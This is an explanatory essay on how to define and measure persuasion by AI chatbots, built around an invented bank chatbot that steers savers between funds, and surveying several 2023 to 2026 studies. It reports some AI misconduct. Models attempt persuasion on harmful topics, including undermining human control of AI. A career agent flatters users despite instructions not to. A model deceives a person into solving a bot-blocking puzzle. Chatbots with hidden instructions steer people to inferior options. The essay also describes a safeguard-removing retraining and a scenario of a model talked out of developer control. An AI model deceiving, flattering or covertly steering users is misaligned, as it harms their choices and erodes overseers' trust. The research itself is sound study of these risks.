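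Dropping intention from the definition makes it harder to know what to do about the result. The bank can delete an instruction in a minute, but changing a reward means retraining the model, and an accidental lean may be hard to notice. A chatbot trained to sell may also get better at it with more training, while there is no particular reason to expect an accidental lean to get stronger.

A sensible compromise is to count every case in which the chatbot changed someone's mind and to record separately why it behaved as it did. Jones and Bergen suggest something like this when they note that their distinction between strategic and non-strategic deception could be extended to persuasion. This would still count the correct answer about fees as persuasion, but readers could use the record to exclude such answers.

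Lawyers may have better reasons to keep intention, because they often have to decide who is to blame. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) use intent to separate systems that manipulate incidentally from those that do so purposefully. But a 2023 draft of the Act, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, covered certain techniques with "the objective to or the effect of" materially distorting people's behaviour, so an effect was enough under that clause. The draft also, however, required manipulative techniques to be "purposefully" manipulative.

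### Effect, attempt and likelihood

O'Keefe also treats success as a typical feature of persuasion, and Burtell and Woodside's word "alter" requires an actual change. Other definitions include failed attempts. The communication scholar Richard Perloff writes that communicators "try to convince" people, and the textbook chapter *A Definition of Persuasion* takes this to mean an attempt that is not always fully successful. Miller and Levine's definition also covers failures, because the intention is still there. El-Sayed and colleagues take a third approach with the wording "likely to convince".

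These definitions can give very different counts for the same conversations. Suppose the chatbot argues for fund B in conversations with 100 savers. Seven switch, including three who would have switched anyway. If an attempt is enough, the chatbot engaged in persuasion 100 times. If persuasion requires an effect, it persuaded four people, and nobody can tell from the transcripts which four. If the arguments must be likely to convince, the count may be 100 or zero, depending on the threshold for "likely".

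Definitions by effect come closest to what a risk assessor cares about, which is what happens to people. But the assessor can't confidently use them to classify a single conversation, because that would require knowing what this saver would otherwise have done. They also make persuasion depend on the listener, so the same false promise about B would count as persuasion with a trusting saver but not with a suspicious one.

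Attempts are easier to recognise than successes, since a reader can usually see from a transcript that a chatbot is arguing for something. A definition by attempt also lets researchers study topics where testing for success would be unethical, such as recruitment to a terrorist group. But it counts a hopeless argument the same as a brilliant one. It also brings back the problem of intention, because nobody attempts something by accident. The chatbots that invent a fact or have an accidental lean change minds without attempting to.

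El-Sayed and colleagues' definition partly avoids both difficulties. Their general account of rational persuasion mentions the sender's intent, but their definition for AI outputs requires neither intent nor a change of mind. A definition that only dropped both requirements would count every sentence a chatbot writes, so theirs relies on the words "likely to convince" to narrow it, and those words may not be adequate. A fraudulent message that fools one reader in 10,000 is unlikely to convince any given reader, but sent to 50 million people it would fool 5,000. An assessor also needs evidence of what is likely, and the best evidence is how often similar messages have worked before.

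### A test that counts only attempts

In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) built the Attempt to Persuade Eval, a test of persuasion attempts. They define an attempt as content with the "apparent goal" of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. "Apparent" means that an observer only has to judge what the text seems to be for. Their main argument for ignoring success is that a message that fails with one person may still work on a more vulnerable one, or on a few people out of millions.

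In the test, one language model is told to persuade a second, which plays a user who starts out disagreeing with some statement. After each of the persuader's messages, a third model reads the conversation so far and labels whether that message is an attempt to persuade, while a fourth checks for refusals. The 600 statements fall into six groups of 100: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that nearly everyone would call harmful, such as torture and human trafficking. Conversations normally last three rounds because the models tended to drift off topic in longer ones.

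Every model attempted persuasion on all the harmless topics. On the clearly harmful ones, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted it about 30% of the time, while some others, including OpenAI's o3, almost always refused. GPT-4o attempted it on 59 of the 100 harmful topics, but when Kowal and colleagues asked it for direct help with the same acts, it refused every time. Its safety training apparently covered requests for help committing a crime much better than requests to persuade someone else to commit one. After Kowal and colleagues retrained a copy of GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, the copy attempted persuasion at least 93% of the time in each of the five categories of harmful topic.

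These figures depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as an attempt. When five models labelled the same GPT-4o conversations, the share of harmful topics with attempts ranged from 56% to 65%, so the choice of judge affects the figures but not the overall result. Kowal and colleagues also had three researchers label a sample of messages that excluded obvious refusals, and the original judge agreed with the researchers' majority label 84% of the time.

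The researchers agreed much less about harmless facts than about the harmful topics, scoring 0.15 and 0.76 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample deliberately included many unusual cases, which probably lowered the score for facts. But it is also harder to tell whether someone who states a true fact is trying to persuade you of it or just informing you, so defining persuasion as an attempt doesn't entirely solve the problem of the saver who asked about fees.

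Finer judgements were even less reliable. Kowal and colleagues told models to persuade with varying intensity and asked the judge to rate the intensity. The judge's accuracy on GPT-4o's messages fell from 86% on the coarsest scale to 2% on a 100-level scale. The researchers therefore kept to yes-or-no judgements.

Some companies' models have since improved. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the test, reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer attempts after it shared the results with their developers. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, then tested models from late 2025. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts on the clearly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro made them about 90% of the time when set to do little reasoning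 before answering, and about 25% when set to do a lot. Models may still rarely refuse to persuade on less extreme topics. In a student project from January 2026, Begmuratov ran the test on four models that anyone can download and found that they attempted persuasion on 85% to 100% of 100 conspiracy theories.

Kowal and colleagues' test gives the model its goal, so it measures whether the model will do as it is told, though they describe it as a measure of "persuasive intent". Of the bank's four chatbots, it covers only the one told to promote fund B. They acknowledge that a system which persuaded people covertly, for example by building a user's trust over time, would need a different test. Inspect Evals' *APE*, a version of the test in a public library of AI evaluations, includes a control condition in which the model gets no instruction to persuade. That condition could reveal a chatbot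 that argues for fund B unasked, but it would probably miss one that merely calls fund A "sluggish", because its judge still checks for an attempt to persuade.

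## Deciding what must change: beliefs, preferences or decisions

A chatbot that keeps calling fund A "sluggish" might change what a saver believes about A, how much she wants it, or which fund she chooses. A definition of persuasion has to specify which of these changes count. The phrase "influence on decision-making" leaves this open because it can be read in two ways.

"Influence on decision-making" can mean changing the decision itself. In this sense, a chatbot has persuaded a saver only if she would have chosen option A and now chooses option B. The phrase can also mean changing a belief, preference or action through the person's decision-making. In this sense, the chatbot has also persuaded a saver who now thinks B is cheaper but sticks with A out of habit.

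Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) focus on the decision. Their economic theory paper, *Bayesian Persuasion*, examines when one person can persuade another "to change her action". Jones and Bergen treat decision-making as the route through which persuasion works. So do El-Sayed and colleagues, whose definition for AI outputs lists "behaviours, beliefs, or preferences" as what may change. Their definition of manipulation adds that manipulative outputs are likely to "subvert or degrade" decision-making. The 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act combined these ideas by banning a technique only if it impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision and thereby caused a decision she would not otherwise have made. The clause would not have covered a chatbot that muddled a saver's thinking without changing her choice.

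Gausen counts even a changed feeling as influence, but she defines persuasion more narrowly, as a model's capability to "directly convince users to adopt beliefs or take actions". A chatbot that only makes a saver anxious has therefore influenced the saver without persuading her. Gausen also gives a reason to care about actions in particular. Someone whom an AI system talks into doing something could let the system copy itself out of its developer's control. For that risk, what the person believes matters only if it leads to the action. With conspiracy theories, another of her examples, the belief is arguably already part of the harm.

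### A simple model of a choice

Economists' standard model of choice relates beliefs, preferences and decisions. In this model, a person picks the option with the highest expected value. To find an option's expected value, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

Suppose a saver has 1,000 pounds to invest. Fund A is steady, and she values its likely gain at 200 points. Fund B is worth 500 points to her if the markets do well and −100 if they do badly. She thinks the markets have a 30% chance of doing well, so B's expected value is 0.3 × 500 − 0.7 × 100 = 80 points, and she picks A. The chatbot can get her to pick B by changing a probability, a value or the options she considers:

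| What changes | What the chatbot does | Expected value of B | Best alternative she considers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A probability | Convinces her that the markets have a 60% chance of doing well | 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 100 = 260 | Fund A, 200 |
| A value | Talks about the trip a large gain would pay for, until that gain is worth 1,000 points to her | 0.3 × 1,000 − 0.7 × 100 = 230 | Fund A, 200 |
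| The options | Compares B only with leaving the money in her current account, so that A drops out of her mind | 80 | Current account, 0 |

A definition that requires a changed belief clearly covers the new probability. It may not cover the talk about the trip, because she needn't learn any facts from it, and it probably doesn't cover the conversation in which fund A never came up. A definition that requires a changed decision covers all three.

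But a definition based on decisions ignores any change in belief that doesn't cross the threshold for a different choice. With these values, the saver switches to B when she thinks the markets have more than a 50% chance of doing well. If the chatbot raises her estimate from 10% to 45%, it has changed her view of the markets a lot, but she still picks A. Another saver whose estimate rises from 49% to 51% moves all his money, though his view has barely changed. The change in the first saver's belief might matter more in the long run, because the next optimistic article she reads could be enough to make her switch.

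Few people do this arithmetic before investing. El-Sayed and colleagues cite Kahneman and Tversky's work on how people depart from the model, for example by giving losses more weight than equal gains. The model can easily be adjusted for some of these departures. If the saver counts B's possible loss double, she needs a probability of about 57% before she switches. Decoys are harder to fit into the model, because adding an option that is worse than B can't make B more attractive in it. If a decoy works, either it changes how she values B or she isn't choosing the way the model assumes.

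Some experiments measure preferences rather than beliefs or decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes one by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. In it, 233 people rated four options for dealing with a financial or emotional problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. They then consulted one of three AI advisers and rated the options again. One adviser was neutral, another had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and the third had the same instruction plus a set of established influence tactics.

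The two advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight. Preferences shifted by as much as 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. One inferior option was a product that doesn't exist, which adds a false option to those a person considers. Another was an oversold product, which presumably works by making a good result seem more likely. The ratings alone would show the same kind of change in both cases. Most participants still called these advisers helpful (86.8% and 78.9% in the financial scenarios), so asking people whether they got good advice would not have revealed the shift.

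### Shaping, reinforcing and changing

Some researchers find even "change" too narrow. In *On Being Persuaded*, first published in 1980, Gerald Miller says that persuasion can shape, reinforce or change a response. Dehnert and Mongeau kept these three verbs in their definition, and El-Sayed and colleagues later did the same.

Shaping happens when someone has no settled response yet, as when a saver who has never invested learns from the chatbot to think of funds as "dynamic" or "sluggish". Changing is the familiar case, in which a saver who wanted A now wants B. Reinforcing strengthens an existing response. A saver who already holds B, for example, might become more certain that she was right.

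Reinforcement leaves the current choice unchanged, so a researcher who counts switches will miss it, but it can affect later choices. Suppose a saver holds B because she thinks the markets have a 60% chance of doing well, and the chatbot raises that to 90%. Then economic news comes out that is twice as likely before a bad market as before a good one. Without the conversation, the news would have cut her estimate from 60% to about 43%, and she would have moved to A. After the conversation, the news cuts her estimate only to about 82%, and she stays in B.

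So the chatbot did change a decision, because she would have chosen differently without it. Comparing her choices before and after the conversation doesn't reveal this change. This is a good reason to define influence by what would have happened otherwise, as Gausen does, and to keep observing people for a while after the conversation ends.

A conversation can weaken a commitment as well. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Harari, 2026) followed up a randomised trial of a career reflection agent that ran on GPT-4o. People who talked to the agent ended up more doubtful and less committed to their career plans than people who did the same programme as a written survey. The agent wasn't arguing for any career. Its developers had told it not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and hardly ever challenged them.

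Harari links the doubt to repeated questioning in the 17,930 turns of conversation. The survey asked for each decision once, while the agent asked again whenever someone hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended up the most doubtful. This link is weaker evidence than the trial itself, because people who were already unsure would hesitate more, so the agent would press them more. Even so, defining persuasion by decisions would overlook the effect on commitment.

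### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader can get a decision that the full facts wouldn't support, even from a listener whose reasoning has no faults. In their best-known example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and a judge wants to decide correctly.

A judge faces 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. Nobody can tell at the start which ones they are, so she gives each a 30% probability of guilt. She thinks convicting an innocent person is exactly as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. With no evidence, she acquits everybody. If the prosecutor runs an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30 who are guilty.

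The prosecutor can do better by choosing a less accurate investigation. He decides whom to question and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report the result honestly, whatever it is. He picks an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones.

The judge knows all this. When she sees an incriminating result, she applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

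P(guilty | incriminating) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That just reaches her threshold, so she convicts. She acquits the other 40 defendants, who she now knows are innocent. The conviction rate is 60%, twice what the truth would have produced. (If she would rather acquit when the probability is exactly 50%, the prosecutor can have the investigation incriminate 29 innocent people instead of 30.)

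No other investigation would get him more convictions. Since the judge reasons correctly, at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty. There are only 30 guilty defendants, so she can't convict more than 60. In general, if the initial probability of guilt is below the threshold, the highest possible conviction rate is that probability divided by the threshold.

The investigation doesn't make the judge's verdicts more accurate. When she acquitted everybody, she was right about the 70 innocent defendants and wrong about the 30 guilty ones. Now she correctly convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is still right about 70, but she sends the other 30 innocent defendants to prison.

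Her average belief doesn't move either. She thinks 60 of the defendants are each 50% likely to be guilty and the other 40 are certainly innocent, which still averages 30%. Someone who measured persuasion by the average change in belief would report no effect, even though the share of defendants convicted had risen from zero to 60%. The prosecutor gets these convictions by changing her beliefs about individual defendants.

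The bank could do the same thing to the saver in the earlier example, who thinks the markets have a 30% chance of doing well and will choose B only if she thinks the chance is at least 50%. It could commission a forecast that is always "promising" when the markets will do well, and is also "promising" in three out of seven cases when they won't. Even if she knows exactly how the forecast works, she will choose B 60% of the time, compared with 30% if the forecast were perfect.

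So correct reasoning doesn't protect a listener from someone who controls what evidence there is, though it does limit what that person can achieve. If only five of the 100 defendants were guilty, the prosecutor could get no more than ten convictions. The model leaves the judge's values and options unchanged, so it covers only one of the three ways to change a choice.

The proof depends on assumptions that later researchers have relaxed. Robertson studies a judge who considers wrongful convictions worse than wrongful acquittals, and finds that the prosecutor still gains even if her aversion to wrongful convictions is extreme, provided he doesn't underestimate it. In the simple version of the example, if the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 60% and the prosecutor plans for 50%, his incriminating results never reach her threshold, so she acquits everyone.

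Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor also knows what share of defendants are guilty. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, imagines a newcomer who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. She can infer little from this about how many are guilty. If half of those convicted were guilty and everyone acquitted was innocent, 20% of all defendants would be guilty. If everyone convicted and half of those acquitted were guilty, the share would be 70%.

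The most important assumption for chatbots is honest reporting. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* drops it, using the example of a central bank's official report on the economy. The country's leader may have replaced the report with a different message, and the firm reading it can't tell. A saver likewise can't tell whether her bank's chatbot is reporting honestly, and she also doesn't know how it picks the facts it mentions. The judge discounts an incriminating result because she knows how easily the investigation produces one. A saver who takes "promising" at face value won't discount it, so she could end up believing much more than the evidence supports.

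The economist Tadepalli's post *Bayesian persuasion*, on the forum LessWrong, applies the model to worries about persuasive AI. A commenter doubts that anyone could list the possible states of the world in most real cases. A defendant is either guilty or innocent, but whether fund B is right for a saver depends on countless things, some of which the saver has never thought of. The objection is fair for a choice between funds, but it mainly limits how precisely the model can predict an effect, and doesn't undermine the proof that a persuader can influence a rational listener.

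### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In the model, the judge's decision follows from her beliefs by definition, but researchers studying real people see the decision and have to infer what led to it. A trial published in October 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how difficult this is.

When experts give work to an AI agent, people usually assume that the experts still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had helped farms in an imaginary cooperative, then recommend extending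 the service to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%.

The task involved five decisions, each with two options that a competent analyst could defend. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to measure productivity | Yield for each unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
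| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare how they changed over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Only the enrolled farms |
| How to weight the farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it to every farm |

For each participant and decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to argue for that option honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly favoured another option. The participants didn't know about any of this.

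On the four decisions about method, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. An option was therefore chosen 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured its rival. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. They switched 53 percentage points more often when the agent disagreed than when it agreed.

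The effect on the final recommendation was much weaker. The agent's lean on that decision moved it by 17 points, and a difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time even if the lean had no effect. The agent may also have led some people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but that result (23 points) was even less certain.

The agent seems to have influenced the recommendation through the earlier choice of methods, so a researcher who looked for influence only in the last step would have found little. In an unplanned analysis by Herdagdelen and colleagues, the agent's leans on the four methods predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Presumably the choice of method pushed the estimate above or below the board's target, and the recommendation followed from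 the estimate. With only 50 participants, the gap between 82% and 61% is about ten people, so its exact size is uncertain.

Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Nobody guessed that the agent's opinions had been fixed beforehand. Participants who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

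The trial has several limits. It used one task with artificial data, and the participants knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had no more than two years' experience as analysts. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. They also told the agent to take sides, which most companies don't do. But an agent without that instruction wasn't neutral either, as it chose the same five options in 91% of runs in a separate check.

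### Persuasion or deference

Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether these analysts "were persuaded or went along" with the agent. Going along is deference, which means accepting someone's choice because it is theirs, without finding the reasons for it convincing. An analyst who now thinks yield per hectare is the better measure has changed her mind. Another might use the same measure because the agent suggested it and she had no strong view.

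There is evidence for both. People who switch sides or repeat the agent's arguments look persuaded. But on 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and on 77% the agent gave its view before they gave theirs. Many of them probably had no opinion yet. In Miller's terms, the agent would then have shaped a response rather than changed one, if it gave them a view at all. KIberblick suggests another explanation, anchoring, in which the first proposal pulls the rest of the discussion towards it.

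The participants' later explanations can't settle this, because people also give reasons for choices they made on other grounds. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with altered prices. The prices influenced both groups' valuations equally strongly. The students admitted this, while the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their own judgement. An analyst who repeats the AI agent's argument may have found it convincing, or may have repeated it only because they were asked for a reason.

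Deferring to the AI can be reasonable. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), says that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the AI-assisted work took a median of 65 minutes instead of 90. An analyst who noticed how good the agent's code was had some reason to trust its other suggestions. But its suggestions about method were chosen at random, so its coding skill was no evidence of their quality.

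Expertise may help more where there is a mistake to catch. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals took a data-science hiring test with an AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often slowed down to check the agent's work. In Anthropic's trial, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, although a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference. Both options in that trial were defensible, so an expert who checked for errors would have found none.

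Researchers could separate persuasion from deference more directly than by asking people. They could give the analysts a second dataset and no agent, since someone who had come to believe in a method would tend to use it again. They could also have the agent state its choice to some participants without arguments. If those participants followed it just as often, the arguments can't have had much effect. Or they could reveal the coin flip and let everyone revise their choices, because a person who relied only on the agent's judgement would then have no reason to keep her choice. This last test is imperfect. People who feel tricked may also reject arguments they had found convincing.

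The same problem arises at the bank if a saver tells the chatbot, "You know more than I do, so I'll take B." Under a definition based on decisions, the chatbot has persuaded her. Under one based on beliefs, the answer depends on which belief the researcher asks about, since she now believes B is probably better but has learned nothing about its fees or risks. Under Jones and Bergen's definition, the chatbot has probably persuaded her too, because trusting an adviser is a way of making a decision and she could have refused. But if she presses "confirm" on whatever the chatbot shows her without considering it, her case is closer to the form with B already ticked.

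Excluding deference makes sense when comparing how well chatbots argue, but not when estimating how much money will move into B, because savers who defer move their money too. These savers may also be easier to win back, since another adviser they trust more could send them to A without having to refute anything.

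## Identifying how the persuasion works

A saver who switched to fund B may have weighed the chatbot's arguments, trusted it to know best, or run out of objections. In each case, the chatbot influenced her through her own thinking, but a developer who wanted to make it less persuasive would need to know which of these happened. The developer would have to find the mechanism, which is the chain of causes from what the chatbot does to what the saver thinks or does.

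Persuasion depends partly on features of the system and partly on psychological processes in the person. Suppose a bank's chatbot praises a saver's questions, and this makes her like the chatbot and check its claims less. The praise is a feature of the system, and her response to it is a psychological process. The same feature doesn't always set off the same process. Praise could make a more cautious saver suspicious, and many people would trust the chatbot without any praise because it carries the bank's logo.

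AI researchers use "mechanism" for both psychological processes and features of AI systems. El-Sayed and colleagues say in a footnote that they mean psychological mechanisms, but later they describe mechanisms as a model's "functionalities and attributes". Jones and Bergen mostly list features of the systems, including how much language models know and how cheaply they write. Cheap writing helps to explain how many savers get a message, but it doesn't explain why any of them believes it.

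### Careful thought and shortcuts

People can't think hard about everything they read. Two theories from the 1980s describe how they cope: Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model and Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model. Both distinguish careful thinking about a message from quicker ways of judging it. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computational research on persuasion, calls them "dual-process" theories.

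"Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message, for example by weighing its arguments and raising questions or objections. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) explain in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that people who elaborate a lot take the "central route", while people who elaborate little take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues. A cue is anything that helps someone judge a message without examining its arguments, such as a confident tone.

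The route depends on motivation and ability. A saver investing her whole pension has more reason to study the fees than one investing 20 pounds. But she would still fall back on cues if she were reading on a crowded train or didn't know what an annual charge is. The theory predicts that careful thinking leads to larger and more lasting changes of mind. Careful thinking can also work against the persuader, because a saver who examines a weak argument may find the flaw in it.

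In the heuristic-systematic model, "systematic" thinking is careful thinking, and the alternative is to apply simple rules (heuristics), such as "experts are usually right" or "a long list of reasons means a good case". People keep thinking until they feel as confident as the decision requires. "The bank recommends it" may be enough for the saver when 20 pounds is at stake, but she reads on when it is her pension. People can also think in both ways at once. She might study the fees carefully but read every ambiguous sentence in B's favour because she assumes the bank's chatbot is an expert.

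The same cue can work in either way. Suppose the chatbot gives a saver 20 facts in favour of B. If she only skims them, the length of the list may impress her. If she reads them, some of the facts may convince her. The list may also affect how carefully she thinks, since 20 facts are hard to check in one sitting. A researcher can't tell from the transcript alone which of these happened.

A common test is to vary the strength of the arguments. If strong arguments for B persuade 30 savers in 100 and weak ones persuade five, the savers must have been paying attention to the content. If strong arguments persuade 16 and weak ones 14, the savers were probably relying on something else.

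Argyle and colleagues tried to make people think harder about persuasive arguments. In May 2024, they had GPT-4 argue with 1,862 Americans about immigration and with 1,819 about whether teachers should bring their own views into the classroom. Some participants read a general message, and others read one tailored to what they had said about themselves. The rest had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued its case or asked questions to help them find their own reasons for changing their minds. All four approaches moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the general message, although the experiment was large enough to detect a difference of two points. This doesn't refute the elaboration likelihood model, because people can answer six questions without thinking any harder than they would when reading a message.

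### Six mechanisms and the evidence for them

El-Sayed and colleagues list six mechanisms that can contribute to harmful persuasion by AI. They compiled the list from workshops and research in fields from psychology to robotics, keeping only mechanisms that existing work clearly links to persuasion. They call the list a starting point. For each mechanism, they name several features of AI systems that may trigger it. The table gives one feature for each, with an invented example from the bank.

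| Mechanism | One feature | At the bank | Main evidence in El-Sayed and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust and rapport | Praise | The chatbot calls a saver's questions unusually sharp | Studies of people with each other, with computers and with robots |
| Anthropomorphism (seeing human traits in something that isn't human) | Saying "I" and "me" | "I feel good about B" | Studies of people with AI, computers and robots |
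| Personalisation | Remembering what the user has said | The chatbot brings up the house she is saving for | Nutrition advice that a computer tailored to each reader |
| Deception and lack of transparency | False authority | The chatbot poses as an independent adviser | Recorded cases and tests of language models |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering | The chatbot treats one bad month for fund A as a trend | Mostly research on how people influence each other |
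| Altered choice environment | Anchoring with a starting figure | "Shall we start with 5,000 pounds?" | Research on how people choose |

Much of this evidence doesn't come from conversations with language models. Some of the features, such as gaze and touch, require a body or an on-screen figure. But since 2024, researchers have tested several of the mechanisms directly by changing something in people's conversations with a current model and measuring the effect.

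**Trust** has the clearest direct test. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short warning that the model was biased against their political party. The conversation still corrected their misconceptions, but 28% less than for people who had read a neutral message. This shows that trust in the model's neutrality matters, but not that praise or politeness creates such trust. El-Sayed and colleagues ask for more research on praise.

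The evidence on personalisation is mixed. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Salvi and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*, compared the model with human persuaders in an experiment. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, GPT-4 with personal information about its listeners had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than humans without it. But that comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't show how much the information contributed. When Argyle and colleagues changed only the tailoring of a message, they found no clear benefit.

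*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 conversations in which a chatbot became less persuasive when people learned that it was meant to persuade them. Deception, which is on El-Sayed and colleagues' list, is harder to assess. In one of their examples, a model pretended to be a person with poor eyesight and got somebody to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. This shows that a model can deceive someone, but not how much more persuasive deception makes it.

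Researchers still largely infer how manipulative strategies and altered choice environments work when AI uses them from how they work when people do. Advertisements can move people through guilt and fear, but a reader may react differently to a chatbot that tries to make her feel guilty. In Anthropic's trial with the analysts, the researchers would have had to vary who spoke first to find out whether anchoring played a part.

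El-Sayed and colleagues' six mechanisms don't include giving people a lot of relevant facts, presumably because the list is about harm. Jones and Bergen do include it, and suggest that a model's wide knowledge lets it clear up misunderstandings and answer obscure objections that most people couldn't. Giving people a lot of relevant facts has also worked best in large experiments.

### Counting techniques and changing them

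The easiest way to look for a mechanism is to read successful conversations and count what the persuader did. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), an interview with a researcher, describes conversations in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans. GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human, used more long words, agreed more often and recommended particular vegan brands. Because these behaviours occurred together, we can't tell from the counts which of them mattered.

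Counting can even make a useless technique look effective. Suppose the bank's chatbot talks to 100 friendly savers and 100 sceptical ones. Half of the friendly savers switch to fund B and only a tenth of the sceptical ones do, whether or not the chatbot flatters them. The chatbot has learned to flatter people who are friendly, so it flatters 80 of the friendly savers and 20 of the sceptical ones:

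| | Friendly savers who switch | Sceptical savers who switch | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flattered | 40 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 42 of 100 |
| Not flattered | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 18 of 100 |

Someone who counted flattery in the transcripts would conclude that it more than doubles the chatbot's success, even though it has no effect. If the bank instead tossed a coin to decide whether the chatbot flattered each saver, the chatbot could not choose whom to flatter. Each group would then contain about 50 friendly and 50 sceptical savers, and about 30 people in each group would switch.

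The same problem affects studies that compare people. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people who trusted language models more were more open to persuasion by them. Trusting people may also differ in other ways, so DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, in which the researchers lowered trust, is better evidence that trust matters. The 2026 study also found fallacies in about one turn in six, for humans and models alike, but this count doesn't show whether fallacies persuade people.

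Randomising a technique doesn't always isolate its effect. An instruction to flatter may also make the chatbot's replies longer, in which case the experiment shows that the instruction had an effect but not that the flattery did. Researchers therefore need to check what else the instruction changed.

### Facts, personal data and model size

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study published in *Science*, tested many features at once. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked to a language model, and rated them again. Between them, the experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. The researchers randomly assigned the model, its instructions and whether it received personal information, and used a control group that had no persuasive conversation.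 They reported these differences:

| What changed | Effect on persuasion, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence, rather than just to be as persuasive as possible | +2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.4 |
| A model trained with ten times as much computation | +1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 rather than from August 2024 | +3.5 |
| A second model choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models only) | +2.3 |
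| A conversation rather than a 200-word message | +2.9 with GPT-4o, +3.6 with GPT-4.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal information made surprisingly little difference. The models had participants' initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions also their age, education and politics. Conversations moved people by 8.5 points without this information, and no method of using it added more than one point. The result doesn't rule out that an assistant with years of information about someone could do better.

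The gain from model size was reliable among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, but not among commercial models, whose developers train them differently. The two versions of GPT-4o in the table are thought to be about the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them must come mostly from their later training. Size seems to matter even less when an already large model sends only a single message. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found sharply diminishing returns in this case.

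The advantage of conversation conflicts with Argyle and colleagues' result. Their experiment was smaller but could have detected a gain of three points, so its size doesn't fully explain the conflict. Newer models may make better use of a conversation, but nobody has tested the two designs side by side.

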